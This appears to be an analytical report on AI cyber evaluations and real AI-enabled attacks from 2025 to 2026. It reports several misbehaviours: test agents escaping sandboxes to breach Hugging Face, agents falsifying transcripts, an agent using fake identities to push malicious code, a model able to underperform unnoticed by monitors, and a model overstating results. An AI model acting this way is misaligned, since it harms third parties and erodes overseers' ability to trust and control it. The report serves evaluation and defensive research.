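Even with a perfect grader, a model may not have done its best. Apollo Research looked for signs that Astra knew it was being tested. OpenAI reports that these signs appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

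More realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. When OpenAI replayed real internal coding tasks with simulated tools, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. All these figures exclude any awareness that a model doesn't write down.

A model that recognises a test has the opportunity to underperform on it, though it may not do so. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without the company's monitors reliably noticing. Because the testers gave the instruction, this is evidence that Astra can underperform this way, not that it tends to.

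The possibility that a model hides its ability still limits what a clean test result can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would do so throughout testing (another invented figure). It would then pass any number of tests at least 5% of the time, so a clean result could reduce the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 20 at most. Under Kaur's formulas, every additional prompt adds evidence, but no number of prompts can reduce the odds further than that. Testers would need another kind of evidence, such as results from training the model on the dangerous task, which is Redwood Research's approach.

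### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with safeguards off and no intended access to the open internet. Some agents (running copies of the models) got out of the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

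OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that agents left for one another. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online.

Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR disagrees with OpenAI about the motive, and concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

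A test designer who kept the solutions off the internet would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but not the one METR describes. METR's account is credible because it had access to raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs, though it relied heavily on AI agents to read that reasoning and says those agents are often unreliable.

Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be counting different things, but AISI and others rely on accurate transcripts to check for cheating.

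The breach led Anthropic to search its own records, and at the end of July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises run with Irregular. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The incidents involved six of 141,006 runs (Willison, 2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case that its original AI-run scan had missed, and a wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

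AISI had its own incident in July, in tests where it had deliberately given agents internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

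### How the companies and their critics explain the incidents

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour. That is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but labs deliberately switch those safeguards off for testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company failed to act on earlier signs. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised against stopping it, saying there was no need. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

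Willison, a software developer and blogger, called Anthropic's incidents less impressive than OpenAI's but "something of a pattern". With AISI's case added, such behaviour probably doesn't need a very rare combination of circumstances. Tasks that seemed impossible don't fully explain it. AISI found that in some runs it had wrongly led agents to believe there was no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

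In July, Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins emphasised the mistaken internet connection. Its September assessment added that the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The two explanations are compatible, since the connection made the break-ins possible and the models' reasoning explains why the models went ahead. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues instead that the September assessment contradicts the July account. The July account was, however, incomplete in a way that made the models look better. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

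### Accidental evidence of ability

The incidents are also evidence of what models can do outside a laboratory. Hugging Face was running a real service with real defences, and nobody there had planted a flaw for the agents to find. OpenAI concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments". The agents succeeded partly by using login credentials that users had left online, but human attackers exploit such mistakes too.

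OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself. The breach doesn't refute this, because the research model did most of the work, but it does reveal a gap in how labs test. ExploitGym scores each agent separately, yet METR found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. Even OpenAI's expert tests of Astra used at most 64 subagents. Few criminals could run 700 agents at once today, but a state could.

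AISI's incident gives weaker evidence of ability, since the most serious attempts failed. It also involved deceiving people, which most hacking benchmarks don't measure. Both incidents can show only that something is possible. Nobody set a budget or chose the targets beforehand, so the incidents can't provide a success rate to compare with a benchmark.

### More restricted tests

Evaluators have since restricted their tests. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and later tested Astra on a version that stays offline. Granting internet access had been common practice, but AISI now requires a reason for it. Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations in October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

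AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. Testing offline stops models from inflating their scores by looking up solutions, but it also withholds tools and information that an attacker could use, so the results are more likely to be too low. AISI hopes to keep most of the realism by controlling which parts of the network an agent can reach.

Clearer instructions help too. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In the results OpenAI published, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that these tests were simulated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

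OpenAI had built its own test after the breach, placing a tempting target next to the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. But Astra made 60 attacks in AISI's test, which shows that a clean result on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

Monitoring for escapes keeps a test more realistic than cutting off the internet does, because it doesn't weaken the model. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that OpenAI's usual monitoring for agents leaving their test environment was off as well. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

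## What real attackers have done with AI models

The break-ins of July 2026 were accidents during testing, but people also misuse models on purpose. Comparing evidence of that misuse with test results is the most direct way to find out whether the tests keep up with attackers, though nobody sees all of the evidence. A lab can watch how people use its own service, and governments and security companies learn about the breaches that victims notice and report. Hardly anyone sees what people do with a model they have downloaded.

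Labs also miss some misuse of their own services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model. The requests seemed to come from the keys' real owners. Anthropic also warns that it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The cases therefore show what some attackers did, but not how common such attacks are.

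### A largely automated espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

The group had built a scaffold that divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a weakness, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

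Anthropic estimates, from the number and speed of the requests, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic can't see what the group did with other models or by hand, so the estimate is too high if the group did much of its work that way.

People still spent little time on each job. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could supervise 24 such jobs at once if they did nothing else.

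The operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Capture-the-flag tests usually measure only whether the model finds the right answer, not how much time an attacker loses to false claims along the way.

Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its report doesn't include the evidence for this. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so its main technical contribution was the scaffold that connected them to Claude.

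### Smaller groups adopt the method

A month before it detected the campaign, Anthropic had described extortion with Claude Code and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025). In the extortion case, people still directed the attack closely. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the more automated method in every class of attacker it investigated. The table shows four cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

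| Activity | What Claude did | What people did | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| espionage against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | ran phishing campaigns, rebuilt malware when security products detected it, sorted stolen data | adjusted the automated system and directed intrusions | a Russian-speaking operator; consistent with public reporting on the group Midnight Blizzard |
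| data theft and extortion | nearly all the work in a theft affecting more than 40 companies in about 34 hours | set general goals | suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters |
| espionage and a search for software flaws, with about 50 organisations targeted | looked for unknown flaws around the clock | built the system and took part in intrusions | Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, two of them identified as undergraduates |
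| attacks on European political parties and media | helped write an exploit and managed other agents | chose the targets | one French-speaking hacktivist |

The attributions are Anthropic's own, and words like "suspected" and "consistent with" show that it is less sure of some than of others.

The group with the two undergraduates doesn't fit threat models that sort attackers by education. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group's own laboratory tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product. The students weren't complete beginners, since one had interned at a security company. But an AI lab that assumed students need help with known techniques would have underestimated them.

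Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers it found used the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Attackers may have found the stronger models too well protected, or they may have used them without Anthropic noticing. A Russian-speaking criminal group wanted a better model than it had and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed.

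Anthropic's biology cases are attempts that it blocked, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO. They are evidence that people try to misuse the models, but they don't show whether a model's advice would have worked in a laboratory.

### What banned users wanted from Claude

A broader sample gives a better idea of ordinary misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods:

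| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| evading defences | 84.4% |
| developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| collecting data from compromised computers | 55.9% |
| moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, while cyber ranges mainly test what a model does once it is inside a network. The ranges are still relevant, because using Claude to move through a network was a better sign of a dangerous user than any other technique. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

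Evasion deserves more testing than it gets. It was the most common category of misuse, but also the skill in which Irregular found almost no difference between Astra and its predecessor. The two results may not measure quite the same thing, because the catalogue's category includes disguising malicious code as well as hiding from people monitoring a network.

Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of the banned accounts they studied as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. The change is too large to be chance in a sample of hundreds of accounts, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned. The risk score combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the real or potential impact, so it doesn't measure the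 probability that an attack will succeed.

The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The espionage group of September 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group's advantage was a scaffold that let Claude combine the techniques into whole attacks. A benchmark that tests each technique separately would not measure that ability.

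### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the attackers were using free scaffolds that security professionals had built to test their clients' networks, often with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers.

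The best known of these scaffolds is ARTEX. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents look for weaknesses, break in and steal data. ARTEX has no model of its own. It can use Claude or GPT, but attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low cost and apparent lack of safeguards against such use.

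The developer released ARTEX in July, and criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies remained available. Infrawatch, a security company, counted 8,105 computers running ARTEX or similar tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these computers presumably belong to legitimate testers.

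iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives results for two large ARTEX campaigns. Microsoft attributes the first in the table to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, and the security company CrowdStrike attributes the second to a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. The last row is the campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025:

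| Campaign | Targets | Known to be compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers of the software supplier ConnectWise | more than 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |
| Vapor Panda | more than 200 | at least 9 | about 4% |
| espionage with Claude | about 30 | "a handful" | perhaps 10% to 20% |

These shares are rough because some victims may not have noticed an attack, and some targets may have received only a brief scan. They are still far below the Astra models' perfect record on Zero Energy. The real attackers mostly had weaker models and spread their effort over many targets, some of which had defenders. In at least one ARTEX intrusion, security software blocked attempts to reach a network's central servers.

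A 4% success rate is enough for an attacker with 200 targets, but a tester who tried only ten similar networks would see no successes about two thirds of the time.

Early figures for real attacks can also be badly wrong. The FBI's alert of 13 November said that the ConnectWise attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The copy in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only "attempted sign-ins". Huntress, the security company that confirmed the 162 compromises, found about one compromise for every 14 attempts. Anyone who used the first version to compare attackers with benchmarks would have greatly overestimated the attackers.

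Investigators can identify some attackers much more firmly than others. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, most of them carried out with ARTEX. In another South Korean case, a hacker used ARTEX and Claude Code agents to steal the data of about 67,000 bank customers, but has been publicly described only as someone who speaks Chinese.

The evidence is weakest for the attacks on US government systems. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*, citing the New York Times, reports that officials increasingly suspect hackers linked to China used ARTEX against an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database, among others. The agencies haven't publicly confirmed this, and China denies it. The FBI's wider warning on 5 December named neither attackers nor victims (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks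 targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

### Faster and cheaper, but mostly not new

The NCSC found that the attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. They got in through leaked passwords, exposed interfaces, badly configured systems and similar weaknesses. AI made the search for these faster, cheaper and more thorough. The NCSC thinks organisations could have prevented nearly all of these attacks with ordinary good practice.

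The FBI stresses instead that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks. Both views can be right, because the NCSC's "typical" attacker is already fairly skilled. An experienced hacker may learn nothing new from ARTEX, even though it lets a beginner do what used to require that experience.

Some of Anthropic's cases are exceptions. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and broke into at least four sites through it. The NCSC learns about attacks from organisations that noticed them, and says that current AI tools are noisy and so easy to detect. A quiet attack through an unknown flaw is less likely to appear in its statistics. It seems safe to conclude that most of the attacks detected that autumn used old methods, but AI may have given some attackers new ones.

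Many attackers don't need the most advanced abilities that labs test for. GPT-6 Luna scored 0% on OpenAI's test of fresh browser flaws, but a model like that might still be good enough to search thousands of companies for a forgotten password. This kind of attacker cares about the cost per company compromised. A lab could measure that by giving a model a fixed budget and many simulated companies with ordinary weaknesses, then counting how many it gets into.

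### How much warning the tests gave

The dates allow a rough comparison between tests and attacks:

| Ability | First public sign in testing or research | First known use by attackers | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| finding unknown flaws in widely used software | 2024 | December 2025 or later | about a year or more |
| cheap automated attacks on ordinary companies | April 2026 | August to September 2026 | four to five months |
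| breaking into a company network, with AI doing most of the steps | April 2026 | September 2025 | none; attackers were about seven months ahead |

In 2024, an AI agent from Google's Big Sleep project found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*).

The middle row has the best example of a useful warning, which came about five months before the wave of attacks. After AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers wrote to businesses on 15 April that attackers would target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector", according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

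The release of ARTEX in July probably explains the delay better than the gap between open and closed models does. The delay roughly matches how far open models trailed closed ones in AISI's tests, but the attackers favoured cheap models over the best open ones and looked for simple weaknesses. No test of a model in April could have predicted when somebody would publish a good free scaffold like ARTEX.

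In the last row, the test was harder than the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which required taking over the whole network without help. The espionage group could settle for less, and people approved the main steps, so its success doesn't contradict the earlier test results. But it does show that a warning can come late if testers wait for a model to complete an attack alone, since a few minutes of human help may be enough for an attack to succeed.

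All the periods of warning in the table are probably too long, because attackers may have started well before anyone caught them.

Anthropic knew from its tests that models were getting better at hacking, but not how quickly attackers would use that ability. In its announcement of the 2025 campaign, the company wrote that its evaluations had shown hacking ability doubling in six months. It said it had expected progress to continue, but was struck by how fast attackers had put these abilities to use at scale.

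### Why ability doesn't translate directly into harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that researchers too often treat a model's success on a hacking benchmark as direct evidence of risk. Assessing risk also requires estimating how often attackers will use an ability and how much harm will follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it makes attacks cheaper, larger or easier, or helps them avoid detection.

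The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's November 2022 release, although experiments had shown that language models could write convincing phishing emails. Another group that counts phishing attacks recorded a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free web addresses. If that explanation is right, the supply of free web addresses limited attackers more than the work of writing emails did.

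Suppose a fraud takes 100 hours of work, five of which go to writing emails. A model that writes perfect emails instantly saves the criminal only those five hours. A scaffold that automates 90 of the 100 hours cuts the work to 10 hours, even if it does each step no better than a person.

British figures also support the argument. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Kaye's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. It counted 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That is a fall of 61%, in a year when the best models' time horizon for hacking grew almost sixfold at AISI's 4.7-month doubling rate. The count covers all attacks, with or without AI, and the NCSC may have changed how it classifies them. The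 count also ends just before the autumn rise. Still, benchmark scores alone would have given no reason to expect a fall.

One reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda is that attackers' habits can change faster than a lab can study them. They rated the use of chatbots as hacking assistants a moderate risk, partly because it gave attackers little practical advantage. In Guru and colleagues' sample, 80% of accounts had misused Claude Code, which can carry out an attack as well as advise on one. Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that by July 2026 the obstacles that had kept criminals from adopting AI, including restricted access and high costs, were starting to weaken. Because a lab has to choose its safeguards before it knows how people will use a new model, it can't wait for evidence of adoption, and a capability test is still the earliest warning it can get.

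Forecasts based on how attackers already work can cover some of what the tests leave out. In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions through existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors", as quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The prediction fits the autumn of 2026 well, though it was too broad to show which year the rise would start.

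### Testing the steps that hold attackers back

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies connect tests with attacks by listing every step an attacker has to complete, often using MITRE ATT&CK, and identifying the steps that require the most skill, time or money. They then test whether a model makes those steps easier, and concentrate their safeguards there. They should revise the list when incident reports show attackers doing something new.

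The list matters because even a test designed for realism can have large gaps. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 questions of the kind they thought attackers would ask a chatbot. None fell under resource development, the MITRE ATT&CK category that includes building attack tools. In Guru and colleagues' sample of banned accounts, 69% used Claude for that category of work. Some of the 100 questions may have covered similar work under other categories, since attackers often write malicious code to hide or steal something. But a tester with access to the banned accounts would be unlikely to have left out resource development.

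The steps that most limit attackers also change over time. Once ARTEX had automated the search for weak points, an attacker's main difficulty might have become finding time to sort through stolen data, or getting past security software. A lab that kept testing models on the step that limited attackers last year would then be measuring an obstacle they no longer face.

### From a real attack to a new test

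Labs usually respond to misuse first by improving detection. After the 2025 campaign, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and added the attack pattern to its safety controls. The study of 832 accounts led it to extend its probes to the behaviour of the riskiest users. It is also developing ways to detect attacks from a sequence of actions, because each action may look harmless by itself.

A lab can turn such a case into a safeguard test by replaying the attacker's requests and recording when the protections intervene. It also needs held-out variations on those requests. For a capability test, the lab has to build a network with similar weaknesses, give the model the same goal and have a person approve the main steps, as the attackers did.

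Only the lab that caught the attacker has the full record of requests, so outside testers have to wait for it to publish something:

| Evidence | Attacks began or investigators noticed them | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage case | mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 | two months |
| FBI alert on ARTEX | August 2026 | 13 November 2026 | about three months |
| study of 832 banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | 3 June 2026 | two to fifteen months |

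Building the test takes more time. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. A test based on a published case could easily be ready only half a year after the attack, and by then criminals may have moved on to better models and tools.

A tester can download a public attack scaffold like ARTEX, connect it to the models that criminals prefer and run it on an existing cyber range within days. This would measure what attackers can do now with their own tools rather than the tester's. Running the same scaffold with a newer model would then show what they could gain by switching.

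It would also check whether the range resembles real networks. ARTEX with a cheap model has already compromised real companies, so the combination can serve as a positive control. If it fails on every simulated network a lab uses, those networks are harder than many real ones or lack the careless mistakes that attackers look for. Another model's failure on them is then weak evidence that it couldn't compromise a real company.
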